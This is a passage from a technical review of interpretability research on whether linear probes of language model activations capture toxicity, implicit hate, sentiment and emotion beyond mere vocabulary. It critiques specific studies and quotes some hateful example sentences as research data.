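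Li and colleagues then used those heads to reduce toxicity, shifting the activations of 30 heads away from the toxic direction while the model wrote. They found that adding toxic training data made toxicity easier to remove. Without the intervention, a model trained with 10% 4chan text was more toxic than one trained on clean data, scoring 49.5 out of 100 on ToxiGen compared with 41.4. With a weak intervention, the 4chan model's score fell to 16.3 and the clean model's to 36.3, while their ability to predict ordinary text worsened by almost the same amount.

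Neither result shows that the model has a better concept of toxicity. ToxiGen is a better test than ParaDetox because most of its toxic statements contain no slur and its benign statements mention the same groups, so a probe cannot succeed just by detecting swear words or names of groups. But the random split puts statements about the same group in both the training and test sets, so a probe can learn the vocabulary of the stereotypes about each group and recognise it in the test set. Li and colleagues do not report a bag-of-words baseline or test on groups left out of the training set.

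The training data have a similar problem. 4chan text contains insults and coded terms as well as thousands of hostile uses of ordinary words, and either could make the probes more accurate. The model with 25% toxic data was also trained on more text, up to 25.7 billion tokens compared with 20.1 billion. A more informative control would add the same amount of text that uses the same offensive vocabulary mostly harmlessly, such as quotations in news reports and academic articles. If probe accuracy rose just as much, knowledge of the offensive words would be the likely cause.

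Li and colleagues also listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, this time using probes fitted to labelled online comments. They counted about 6 toxic tokens for the clean model and about 11 for the model trained with 4chan data. The clean model's list includes "hate", "fool" and "Gay", and the other list includes "stupid", "worst", "Jew" and "Jews". As with the earlier vocabulary lists, this method can only return words, but the group names suggest that part of the direction reflects who the comments are about.

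### Hate without an offensive word

Implicit hate disparages people through stereotypes, irony, insinuation or coded terms. The Implicit Hate Corpus collects examples from the Twitter accounts of US extremist groups. *SMARTER* (2025) lists the corpus's six categories: white grievance, incitement to violence, inferiority language, irony, stereotypes and misinformation, and threats and intimidation. One tweet in the incitement category reads "White Alabama is counting on you." Every word is harmless, and a reader has to know or guess who is speaking to see the problem.

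A system that depends on offensive words should fail on hateful texts that contain none. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) showed this for AutoMod, the automatic chat filter of the streaming platform Twitch. AutoMod caught only 6% of the hateful examples from the Implicit Hate Corpus and 7% of those from ToxiGen. The researchers then took 110 offensive messages without slurs that had passed the filter and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod blocked all 110. How AutoMod works is secret, and it may combine several methods, but on these texts it behaved much like a word list.

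Language model activations represent more than the presence of toxic words. The closest thing to a large-scale probe of implicit hate is an experiment by Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues (2025) in *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets*. They removed the explicitly hateful tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus, which left 5,460 implicitly hateful and 13,206 harmless ones. They trained a small classifier on the output of frozen embedding models, which turn a text into one vector. The best of these models, NV-Embed, is a modified version of the language model Mistral 7B.

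The classifier labelled 83.8% of the tweets correctly, compared with 70.7% for always answering "not hate". Its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives both classes equal weight, was 79.8 out of 100. Retraining the whole model as well raised macro-F1 only to 81.2, so the frozen vectors already contained most of the information useful for the task. The harmless tweets also came from extremist accounts, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising their style.

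Cheremetiev and colleagues call this linear probing, but their classifier has two layers and a nonlinear step between them, so it may have computed part of the answer itself. Nor do they report what a bag-of-words classifier would achieve. Tests on other datasets give some idea of how much the result depends on the corpus:

| Test data, after training on the Implicit Hate Corpus | Frozen NV-Embed: macro-F1 | Retrained NV-Embed: macro-F1 |
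|---|---|---|
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 79.8 | 81.2 |
| ToxiGen | 76.6 | 84.8 |
| SBIC (social media posts with biased implications) | 72.7 | 77.0 |
| DynaHate (texts written to fool a classifier) | 65.6 | 72.6 |

The drop is smallest on ToxiGen and largest on DynaHate, whose writers often changed a text as little as possible to reverse its label. We would expect this if the classifier had learned partly from vocabulary, although the datasets also define hate differently. The NV-Embed classifier's errors also suggest that it learned partly from vocabulary, since it tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful ones about the American far right.

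In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) tested whether implicit and explicit hate share a direction. They averaged the activations of hateful texts and of harmless texts, then assigned each new text to the class whose average was more similar to it. This method is closely related to the difference-in-means probe. When they fine-tuned the encoder BERT on HateXplain, a dataset of explicit hate, and computed the averages from the Implicit Hate Corpus, the macro-F1 on implicit hate was 61.5, compared with 73.8 when they fine-tuned on implicit hate. A model fine-tuned on explicit hate can therefore separate implicit hate from harmless text to some extent, but much less well than one fine-tuned on implicit hate.

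Averages from explicit hate often also work for implicit hate, and vice versa. Proskurina and colleagues took a BERT model fine-tuned on the explicit dataset OLID and replaced its averages with those from each of the other datasets, including both implicit ones. The model kept at least 95% of its macro-F1 with each replacement. The two kinds of hate seem to share a direction in the model, but this may be a product of fine-tuning, which trains a model to separate hateful from harmless texts. The result therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model has such a direction. The models were also small, with just over 100 million parameters.

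The same method improved two existing safety filters. Llama-Guard-3-1B, which Meta trained to flag unsafe content, had a macro-F1 of 52.7 on the Implicit Hate Corpus when its own verdicts were scored. This rose to 62.3 when the researchers classified its activations by their similarity to the class averages. Some of the gain comes from specifying what counts as hate, since the filter's own category, unsafe content, is broader. Even so, the filter's activations contained information about implicit hate that its verdicts did not reflect.

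Proskurina and colleagues also argue that implicit hate needs deeper processing. They stopped each forward pass at the first layer where the text's representation was clearly closer to one class average. In the 12-layer model OPT-125M, the average exit layer was 9.5 for HateXplain and 8.9 for OLID, both explicit, and 8.5 and 10.2 for the two implicit datasets. The implicit datasets had both the earliest and the latest average exits, so these results don't support a simple rule that models recognise explicit hate early and implicit hate late.

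As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have decomposed a model's activations on an implicit-hate dataset into sparse features. It is therefore unknown whether the information in these activations comes from features for insinuation and contempt, or from many weak features for words such as "invaders" and "deport". The toxicity features in *Breaking Bad Tokens* do not resolve this, because the search that found them selected for offensive words.

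### Quoted and reclaimed words

Offensive words also occur in harmless texts. A victim may quote an insult in a complaint, and a teacher may explain what a slur means. Philosophers call this mentioning a word rather than using it. People also quote offensive words with approval, so quotation alone does not make a text harmless. *ToxiFrench* therefore distinguishes quoting with endorsement, quoting without it, and mentions in which the writer's attitude is unclear.

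Researchers have long used functional tests for such cases, in which each group of short examples checks one ability. HateCheck, published in 2021, contains 3,728 examples, including quoted hate, reclaimed slurs and misspelled insults. In September 2026, Wang and Song used it in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* to test four current models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four did well overall, with accuracies of 95.3% to 96.6% when averaged over the hateful and harmless classes.

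MiniMax flagged 27 of 173 texts that quote hate speech to challenge it. In its explanations, it often identified the phrase as a quotation but still classified the text as hateful. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its verdicts. If they do, it recognised the quotation but treated repeating the phrase as hateful in itself. The disagreement would then be about what counts as hate, and a probe for quotation might work well on the same model.

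Reclaimed slurs are harder because the same sentence can be friendly from a member of the group and hostile from an outsider, and the text may not identify the speaker. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless HateCheck examples about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 errors on examples about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song compared only sentences that exist in the same form for all seven groups, GLM's excess error for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

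AutoMod did much worse on harmless uses of sensitive language. Shukla and colleagues chose 20 sensitive phrases that were not slurs and had GPT-4o use them in educational or empowering statements. The filter blocked 89.5% of these statements at its medium setting and 98.5% at its strictest, although Twitch's rules allow such uses when the intent is clear.

### Neutral identity terms

Words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "Black" are not offensive, but they are common in hateful text. A classifier trained on such text can learn to treat the words themselves as evidence of hate. In the late 2010s, researchers began to test for this by changing only the group named in a sentence. A concept detector should usually give both versions the same label.

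Recent models still fail this test. The NV-Embed classifier of Cheremetiev and colleagues gave "They are stupid" a hate probability of 0.41. The probability rose to 0.53 when the subject was "White people", 0.65 when it was "Black people" and 0.69 when it was "Jews". Some increase is reasonable, since an insult to an unspecified "they" may not target a protected group, but that reason cannot explain the differences between the named groups.

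The group names are also easy to find in the activations. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) fitted probes on three models with seven or eight billion parameters to predict which race or ethnicity a ToxiGen statement mentions. The probes reached accuracies of around 75%, and the tokens closest to their directions were mostly names of groups and places, such as "Asian", "Mexico" and "tribes". A toxicity probe can pick up these directions whenever its toxic training examples name certain groups more often than its harmless ones do.

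Identity terms can also cause a model to miss hate. Wang and Song inserted each of seven groups into 325 hateful sentence patterns. Hy4 missed statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. Hy4 classified "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as hate speech. The first verdict is defensible because "women like you" can be a remark to one woman, but Hy4 also missed "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general.

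A detector of hostile words would have classified all seven versions the same way. The models' classifications depended on the combination of hostile words and target group, so these errors are not simply lexical, even though changing a single word causes them. Giving the models HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gaps only to 6.7 and 2.6 points, and neither change was statistically significant. BERT classifiers had shown a similar weakness in 2021, misclassifying abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups.

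### Dialect

Wang and Song note in their review of the field that earlier classifiers also flagged African American English as toxic too often. A dialect includes grammar and spelling as well as words, but a classifier can use it the same way it uses individual words. If annotators misread friendly messages in the dialect as rude, or if the training data contains few harmless examples of it, the classifier learns to treat features of the dialect as evidence of toxicity.

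Probes can detect this kind of variation easily. *It's How You Ask* (2026) compared writing styles associated with women and with men in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. A linear probe distinguished the styles with 98.8% accuracy at layer 5 of 28, but predicted the gender of the name at the end of the message with only 71.7% accuracy. If style differs between the toxic and non-toxic examples in a dataset, a probe can therefore use it as a shortcut.

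These figures concern gendered style, and we shouldn't assume without a test that they also apply to African American English. No results from 2025 or 2026 seem to measure how a toxicity probe on a current language model scores equivalent harmless messages in African American and standard American English. Proskurina and colleagues find expressions from African American English in both the hateful and the harmless texts of their datasets. This reduces the risk that a probe will associate the dialect with toxicity but does not remove it, because the probe can still rely on a difference in how often the expressions occur in each group.

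## Sentiment: word polarity and what the sentence does to it

A classifier that only detects words should make more mistakes on sentiment than on explicit toxicity, because the rest of a sentence often changes what an evaluative word contributes. A comment that contains "idiot" is usually rude, but a film review that contains "good" may be unfavourable, because reviewers also write "not good" and "good actors, wasted". Most measurements show this difference, although its size depends on the length of the texts and the strength of the word-based baseline. The evidence about where in a model words and context combine is much weaker.

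### Why adding up words fails

"The film was good" and "The film was not bad" are favourable reviews, while "The film was not good" and "The film was bad" are unfavourable. A simple classifier might give each word a fixed score, add the scores, and call a text favourable if the total is above zero. With +2 for "good", −2 for "bad", −3 for "not" and 0 for the other words, the favourable reviews total 2 and −5, and the unfavourable ones total −1 and −2, so the classifier misclassifies only "not bad". Changing the score of "not" to +3 corrects this error but gives "not good" the highest total of the four.

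No other scores would work either. Let g, b and n be the scores of "good", "bad" and "not", and let c be the total for everything the four reviews share. To classify all four correctly, the scores would have to satisfy

g + c > 0

g + n + c < 0

b + c < 0

b + n + c > 0

Adding the first and last lines gives g + b + n + 2c > 0. Adding the middle two gives g + b + n + 2c < 0, which is a contradiction.

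The word "not" changes the polarity of another word rather than having a fixed polarity of its own, so its effect is closer to multiplication than to addition. Lee and Kondor built an artificial version of this problem with two hidden variables, each +1 or −1, and a label that records whether they are equal. When they embedded the variables in 64-dimensional vectors, a linear probe predicted the label correctly 50.1% of the time, which is chance. A probe that could multiply pairs of vector entries made no errors.

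A linear probe on a language model also only adds up its weighted inputs. If the probe still handles negation correctly across many different words, the layers below it must already have combined the negation with the word it modifies. Negation is therefore a useful test of both the model and the probe.

A bag-of-words baseline can avoid part of the problem by giving the pair "not good" its own score. That helps when the two words are adjacent, but not in a sentence like "nobody could call this good".

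Intensifiers cause a similar difficulty. "Very" should raise the score of "good" and lower that of "bad", so no single score for "very" is right. The polarity of other words depends on the topic, so "terrifying" is positive in a review of a horror film but negative in a review of a dentist. Sarcasm is harder still. To see that "Great, another meeting" is a complaint, a reader has to know that people seldom look forward to meetings.

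### How much vocabulary alone predicts

Lee and Kondor measured how well vocabulary alone predicts the labels in several standard datasets. They compared a logistic regression on single words and pairs of adjacent words, with more weight on words that are rare in the collection, with linear probes on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. They also transferred these probes to other models using only unlabelled texts, which they ran through both models to fit a linear map between the activations. The toxicity and jailbreak texts are messages that users sent to chatbots (a jailbreak is an attempt to make a model break its rules), and the sentiment texts are film reviews. They scored each method by AUROC.

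| Concept | Words and word pairs only | Probe on Qwen-2.5-7B | Probe moved to Qwen-2.5-3B | Probe moved to Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 |
| Toxicity | 0.903 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 |
| Sentiment | 0.834 | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 |

For sentiment, the model's activations add about 14 points over the words alone, whereas for jailbreaks they do slightly worse than the words. Lee and Kondor attribute the sentiment gain to phrases like "not bad", to sarcasm and to the scope of negations. This explanation is plausible but remains a guess, because they do not sort the baseline's errors by type. The gap is smaller for ten emotion labels, where *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports 54.6% accuracy from word counts and 63.6% from the best layer.

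A high baseline score shows that vocabulary is enough to do well on a dataset, but not that the probe relies on vocabulary. Lee and Kondor therefore removed every test text that contained any of the 50 most predictive words for its concept. On toxicity, the baseline fell from 0.904 to 0.751, while the probe transferred to Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 0.951 to 0.969. On sentiment, the baseline fell from 0.845 to 0.702 and the probe only from 0.966 to 0.944. (The baseline's starting scores differ slightly from the table's because Lee and Kondor report two sets of figures.) The toxicity probe therefore does not depend on those 50 words, though it may still depend on rarer offensive ones. The test was impossible for jailbreaks because every jailbreak attempt in the test set contained at least one of the 50 words for that concept.

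The sentiment baseline may be weaker than it needs to be. The film reviews come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of 10,662 one-sentence reviews in which annotators also rated the phrases inside each sentence. *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013) introduced it to test models that build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats each word as independent evidence, classified 81.8% of the sentences correctly from single words and 83.1% from pairs of adjacent words. The paper's network, which combined phrases according to the grammar of the sentence, reached 85.4%.

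These figures are accuracies and Lee and Kondor's are AUROCs, so they are not directly comparable. If the scores of favourable and unfavourable reviews follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of 81.8% corresponds roughly to an AUROC of 0.90, and an AUROC of 0.834 to an accuracy of about 75%. The classifiers and test sentences also differ. Still, Lee and Kondor's baseline improved quickly with more data, from an AUROC of 0.61 with 100 labelled reviews to 0.71 with 500 and 0.845 with all of them. Against a word-based classifier as good as the one from 2013, the activations' advantage would be closer to 7 points than 14.

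The advantage also depends on the model. Lee and Kondor's sentiment probes on two small research models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, reached only 0.859 and 0.885, a little better than their word baseline and no better than the estimate for the 2013 classifier. A sentiment probe on a small model may therefore do no more than count words, even if a probe on a larger model does much better.

### From a sentiment neuron to a sentiment direction

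Researchers knew before the rise of transformers that a model trained only to predict text can learn to represent sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units to predict the next byte of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. When they fitted a logistic regression to the network's units, a single unit carried almost all of the information useful for predicting sentiment. A threshold on that unit correctly classified 92.30% of long IMDB film reviews, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units.

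Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. Its positive value produced favourable reviews, and its negative value produced complaints.

The IMDB result is weak evidence that the "sentiment neuron", a well-known example of a learned concept, captures more than the words in a review. A classifier using phrases of up to three words scored 91.87% on the same reviews, less than half a point lower. On Yelp reviews of local businesses, a classifier using phrases of up to five words scored 95.64%, slightly better than the whole network's 95.22%. But on the single sentences of SST, the network reached 91.8%, far above the word-based classifiers of Socher and colleagues.

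Length probably explains much of the difference. A long review contains dozens of evaluative words, so negating a few of them seldom changes the overall sentiment. In a single sentence, one "not" can determine whether the sentiment is positive or negative. A probe can therefore score very well on long reviews without handling negation. The Yelp reviews were also unlike the product reviews the network was trained on, which probably lowered its score on them.

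Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for sentiment in transformers, expecting to find it as a direction in the residual stream rather than in a single unit. They filled a review template ("I thought this movie was …, I … it") with positive or negative adjectives and verbs, then used five methods to find a direction that separates the positive adjectives from the negative ones. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the directions from logistic regression and difference in means had a cosine similarity of 0.99. The same two methods gave almost unrelated directions in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. The methods probably agree on the template reviews because the positive and negative versions differ in little besides polarity.

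A direction fitted to isolated adjectives might represent only the polarity of words. Tigges and colleagues tested this with 27 negated phrases such as "You never fail" and "Don't doubt it". In layer 1, words like "fail" and "doubt" score as negative. By layer 10, the scores of the negated words had changed sign in 78% to 100% of the examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. The sample is small, but the test suits the question because a direction that represented only word polarity would score a word the same with or without negation. Sofroniew and colleagues later found a similar effect with emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

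This kind of correction can use only context that comes before the word, because a token in GPT-2 receives information only from earlier tokens. The vector at "doubt" can reflect a preceding "don't" but not a later qualification. In "A brilliant idea, if only they had used it", the vector at "brilliant" cannot contain the disappointment that follows, so the model has to combine the two at a later token.

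Tigges and colleagues found that models store sentiment at later tokens, including punctuation. They gave Pythia-2.8B short stories about two people, such as "John hates parties, and avoids them whenever possible", and asked how one of them would feel about an invitation. When they replaced the information at the phrases about parties with information from the opposite attitude, but left the commas unchanged, the model's preference for the correct answer fell by 38%. Replacing only the information at the commas reduced it by 37%. When the researchers inserted 22 irrelevant tokens after each statement of preference, the full stop at its end mattered 15% more than the statement itself.

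The effect also appeared in real reviews. Tigges and colleagues took SST reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, then removed the sentiment direction at every token in every layer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%. Guessing would give 50%, so the model lost 38 of its 50 points above chance, or 76%. Removing the direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, or 36% of the margin above chance. Removing random directions made a difference of less than 1%.

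A comma has no polarity, so the sentiment stored there must come from other words. This helps explain how a probe that reads only the last token, often a full stop, can classify a whole review. The stored sentiment might reflect the meaning of the clause, or attention might simply copy the polarity of "hates" to the comma. Repeating the experiment with "John doesn't hate parties" would help distinguish the two.

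The direction is also only part of how the models represent sentiment. In Pythia-1.4B, Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped their components along the direction. With a direction optimised to change the model's answer, the swap reversed every answer on the template reviews but only 53.5% on SST. With a difference-in-means direction, it reversed 81.8% on the template reviews and 17.4% on SST. The researchers suspect that the direction would split into several more specific ones, and they note that a direction optimised on a small dataset may not suit other texts.

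### Patching GPT-2 layer by layer

Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, tried to locate the layers where GPT-2 detects sentiment words and those where it takes context into account. To measure sentiment, Hatua fitted a linear probe to the model's final layer. The probe classified 95% of held-out texts correctly. Hatua then copied activations between paired sentences, one layer at a time, and recorded how much the probe's output changed.

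In the first set of experiments, on 1,000 cases, Hatua replaced the activations at a single positive word with those of a negative word. The effect was largest in layer 0 and generally stronger in layers 0 to 3 than in later layers. It also varied little between contexts in those layers, with an average variability of 0.038, compared with 0.356 in layers 4 to 11. Hatua concludes that the early layers detect the polarity of words largely independently of context.

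The second set used 8,000 sentence pairs to study context, including negation, intensifiers, sarcasm and domain. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46% of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39% and layers 0 to 3 for 15%, although Hatua had expected the strongest effects in the middle layers. These results suggest that GPT-2 detects sentiment words first and integrates context mainly in its last four layers, using the same mechanism for most kinds of context.

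The order is plausible, but the method would produce much the same pattern in almost any model. In layer 0, the vector at a word's position still mostly encodes which word it is, so replacing it with another word's vector is nearly the same as changing the input word. Every later layer then processes the substitute, so the effect will be large whenever the word matters at all. The same replacement in a late layer has less effect because attention has already carried the information to other positions. The decline after layer 0 therefore shows when information leaves the word's position, but it is little evidence of which layer recognised the word's polarity.

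The variability figures have a related problem. Replacing "good" with "bad" should make a plain sentence more negative and a negated sentence more positive. A change in layer 0 passes through all the layers that handle negation, so its effect on the final probe should depend heavily on context. Hatua's figure of 0.038 suggests either that the test contexts did not change what the words contributed, or that the measure recorded only the size of each effect. In either case, the figure would not show that the early layers ignore context.

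The late peak for context has an even simpler explanation. The probe takes its input from the last layer, so replacing activations in layer 11 replaces almost exactly that input. By that layer, any difference between two sentences, whatever its cause, has had time to affect the activations.

A peak in the last layer, layer 11, cannot be a sign that the model is integrating context. One of Hatua's supposedly contextual categories also peaks there, although it only replaces strong positive words with strong negative ones, such as "incredible" with "abysmal", and leaves the context unchanged.

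Other categories do not test what their names suggest. One sarcasm pair changes "Perfect, amazing weather" to "Perfect, decent weather". Both versions are sarcastic, and a word detector would respond to the difference. The negation pairs add or remove a word, which shifts every later token, and Hatua does not explain how the patching aligned the tokens. The domain pairs are better because they keep "haunting" and change "horror movie" to "romantic comedy". This category peaks in layer 2, contrary to the main conclusion, although "horror" and "romantic" also have some polarity.

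The counts do not agree either. Hatua describes 14 contextual phenomena but reports results for 15. Eight of them peak in layer 11, which the paper gives as both 57% (8 of 14) and 53% (8 of 15). The extra phenomenon is probably "conditional vs actual", which appears among both the early peaks and the late ones. It is harder to explain the paper's claims that 13 of the 15 phenomena have their three largest effects in layers 9 to 11 and that 7 of the 15 have their single largest effect in layers 0 to 2. Both cannot be true of the same measurement, and Hatua does not define a second one. The test of word positions also uses 2,000 pairs, although the dataset for that part of the study has 1,000 cases.

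Hatua's results fit Tigges and colleagues' finding that a word's score can change as the layers take its context into account, but they don't establish that GPT-2 does most of this contextual processing in layers 8 to 11. Tigges and colleagues found that directions learned from their template worked best on SST near the middle of the model, which they tentatively took as a sign that the middle layers form more abstract representations.

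Later work gives a reason to distrust any single range of layers. Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, note that one earlier study found emotions in the early layers and sentiment in later ones, while another found emotions in the middle. They suspect that differences in datasets and prompts explain the conflict, and their own emotion probes support this. On tweets without an instruction, probes on Llama-3.1-8B reached their maximum accuracy of 57% by layer 3 of 32. With an instruction to identify the emotion, accuracy kept rising to 81% at about layer 25. A model may compute some of this information only when its task requires it. Maheswaran and Desarkar also found that patching worked well only when they replaced several consecutive layers at once, so patching one layer at a time, as Hatua did, may miss information spread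 across layers.

### Which features predict a sentiment score

Palit and colleagues applied Concept-Targeted Attribution, their method for tracing a probe's score to sparse features, to sentiment as well as toxicity. They trained the sentiment probe on SST-2, the version of SST that labels texts only as positive or negative. At layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B, the probe classified 80.1% of the validation texts correctly, compared with 90.0% for the toxicity probe at layer 22. In Llama-3.2-1B, the sentiment probe reached only 63.0%.

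As with toxicity, they tried to predict the probe's margin on 100 prompts from the presence or absence of 100 features. They report the result as R², the share of the variation in the margins that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y and ŷ are again the actual and predicted margins, and ȳ is the average margin. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the predictions are no better than always guessing the average. For sentiment, R² peaked at 0.23 in layer 10 and was 0.08 in layer 21. In several layers between those two it was negative, so guessing the average would have worked better.

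Palit and colleagues conclude that the polarity of a film review depends on the structure of the whole sentence, including metaphor and negation. They think the probe reads a continuous direction that a list of features cannot recover. This may be right, but a probe that responds only to words could give the same result. Abusive comments repeat a few swear words, so one or two features can be present in half of them. Reviewers use hundreds of different words to praise or condemn a film, from "luminous" to "plodding", and most of these would occur in only one or two of 100 prompts. No small set of features would then predict the score, even if the score depended entirely on vocabulary. A useful control would be to predict the margins from the 100 most common words in the same prompts. If that also failed, we could not infer anything about sentence structure from the low R².

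The probe's accuracy supports this doubt. It is 80.1%, slightly below the 81.8% that Socher and colleagues obtained from single words in 2013. The two figures come from different training and test texts, so the gap itself means little. But counting words can match the probe's accuracy, so we don't need to invoke metaphor or negation to explain it.

When Palit and colleagues removed about 203 features that belonged only to the probe's graph, the average sentiment score in Gemma-2-2B fell from 28.3 to −12.1. Removing about 394 features that belonged only to the next token's graph barely changed the score. The first group clearly contributes to the score, yet the presence of features is a poor predictor of how high the score will be. This suggests that recording only which features are present, and not their strength, loses much of the information.

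Two of the examined features are closely tied to vocabulary. L6/F4508 is present in more than half of the positive prompts and is active on superlatives and other emphatic praise, but also on the same words in factual proper names, such as "best" in the name of a hotel chain. This makes it a lexical feature and raises the question of how a sentiment probe would classify a list of company names. L7/F5701 is active on expressions of surprise, regret and suspicion. These are more common in unfavourable reviews but also occur in favourable ones, for example when a critic is pleasantly surprised.

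### One feature with two names

The most informative feature in the sentiment analysis was L0/F4345, the supposed detector of expletives and slurs from the toxicity analysis. It was present in 87 reviews and was about equally active in favourable and unfavourable ones. Palit and colleagues therefore interpret it here as a feature for the evaluative register of film reviews.

Neither name fits both experiments, because few film reviews contain slurs and few rude comments on Reddit and Twitter read like film reviews. Emphatic, informal judgement could be what activates the feature in both kinds of text. Alternatively, the feature may be only weakly active in the reviews and still rank among the most active features because the reviews are short.

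Its high rank in the sentiment analysis does not reliably indicate its meaning either. The feature is present in 87 of the 100 reviews, so its regression weight depends on comparing those with only 13 others, and a few unusual reviews could change it. If half of the reviews were favourable, the feature's presence could identify the polarity of at most 63 correctly, and only if all 13 reviews without it had the same polarity.

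The conflict shows that a feature's name is an incomplete description. A name like "expletives and slurs" can be right in two separate ways: most texts with expletives may activate the feature, and most texts that activate the feature may contain expletives. Examples of strong activation provide some evidence for the first. The second depends on the mix of texts. It may hold for abusive comments, where offensive words are common, and fail for film reviews, where the feature is present 87 times and slurs are rare. Researchers should therefore report a name with both rates, the texts used to measure them, and examples of both weak and strong activation.

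The choice of name also affects the conclusion about toxicity. If L0/F4345 responds to emphatic judgement in general, only one of the two main toxicity features is specific to offensive words, and the probe partly measures register. Running the toxicity probe on film reviews that contain no offensive words, and on neutral prose of the same length, would help to show which name is right. If the feature raises the toxicity scores of the reviews, "expletives and slurs" is too narrow a name for what the probe detects. If it is only weakly active in them and hardly affects their scores, the name fairly describes the feature's role in the toxicity probe, and the feature's presence in 87 reviews mostly results from how Palit and colleagues counted.

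## Emotion conveyed without emotion words

Film reviewers state their opinions, so a classifier can get many reviews right by counting evaluative words. But a story can show that a woman is grieving by describing her kitchen table, without using "grief", "sad" or any other word for a feeling. A probe that recognises the emotion in such a text can't be detecting its name, but it may be detecting other words that strongly suggest grief, such as "urn" or "funeral". Experiments with such texts are the best evidence that language models represent affect (emotional content of any kind) beyond the words that name it, but most of them can't rule out that the models are only detecting words like "urn".

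### Detecting affect and naming the emotion

In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) tested six models on 96 vignettes, short scenes each written to evoke one emotion. Each of eight emotions, including grief, rage, terror and ecstasy, has 12 vignettes spread over three kinds of situation. Grief, for example, follows a death, a ruined career or the end of a relationship. The vignettes contain no emotion words or descriptions of anyone's inner state, and each has a neutral counterpart on the same topic. For comparison, Keeman took 80 texts that do name emotions from an existing crowdsourced collection.

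The prompt contains two example texts labelled with emotions, followed by the new text and "Answer:". The probes take the activations at that final colon as input. One probe classifies texts as emotional or neutral, and another distinguishes between the eight emotions.

| Model | Emotional or neutral, no emotion words | Which emotion, with emotion words | Which emotion, no emotion words |
|---|---|---|---|
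| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.933 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.989 |

These figures are AUROCs, so chance is 0.5 in every column. Without emotion words, the probes still detect affect almost perfectly, but their scores for identifying the specific emotion drop by 1% to 7%, with smaller drops in larger models. The two examples in the prompt do not explain the result. When Keeman removed them for Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, the probe for detecting affect still scored 1.000 and the probe for identifying the emotion scored 0.938.

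Keeman concludes that models perform two separable computations, one that detects emotional significance and one that identifies the emotion, and that only the second depends on keywords. One set of features could also explain the scores. If a model had eight noisy emotion features and no general feature for affect, a probe could detect affect by adding the eight together, and the noise would rarely matter. To name the emotion, the probe would have to compare the features, and the noise would cause errors. Detection would then be easier than naming even though both relied on the same features.

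The texts with and without emotion words also come from different writers, so some of the drop may reflect style or topic. But probes fitted to one collection work fairly well on the other. Those fitted to the texts with emotion words scored 0.81 to 0.94 on the vignettes, and those fitted to the vignettes scored 0.92 to 0.96 on the texts with emotion words. One writer's habits cannot explain these scores, because each probe was tested on texts by other people.

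Keeman also removed one layer's attention block at a time and measured how well the model itself named the emotion. In Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, removing any one of 12 of the 16 attention blocks cut accuracy on the vignettes by more than 20%. On the texts with emotion words, only one block had that large an effect. The small model therefore seems to need much more of its network when the text doesn't name the emotion. Part of the difference could be because the vignettes are harder, so any damage to the model makes it get more of them wrong. In Gemma-2-9B, no single attention block was critical for either kind of text.

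### What the patching shows

To test the separation causally, Keeman took activations from texts that name an emotion and copied them into the model's forward pass on a vignette. A patch counted as successful if it shifted the prediction toward the source text's emotion. Patching succeeded in up to seven of eight pairs where the source and vignette had the same emotion, and in all 17 pairs where the emotions differed, such as rage copied into grief.

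Keeman infers that the patch carries a general signal that the content is emotional, and that the model then gets the correct emotion from the vignette. This inference does not fit the definition of success. If copying rage into a grief vignette moves the prediction toward rage, the patch has carried rage and not just a general signal. The lower rate for matching emotions also has a simple explanation, because a model that already predicts "grief" has little room to move toward it. The result would support the general signal only if the predictions had moved toward the vignette's own emotion.

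The researcher replaced the vector at the final colon, from which the model produces its answer, and in Llama-3-8B Instruct the patch worked best at layer 26 of 32. Patching that position so late comes close to replacing the answer itself, as with Hatua's late-layer results for sentiment. The experiment shows that the model can use activations from a text with emotion words while it processes one without them, but it is not good evidence that detecting affect and naming an emotion are separate.

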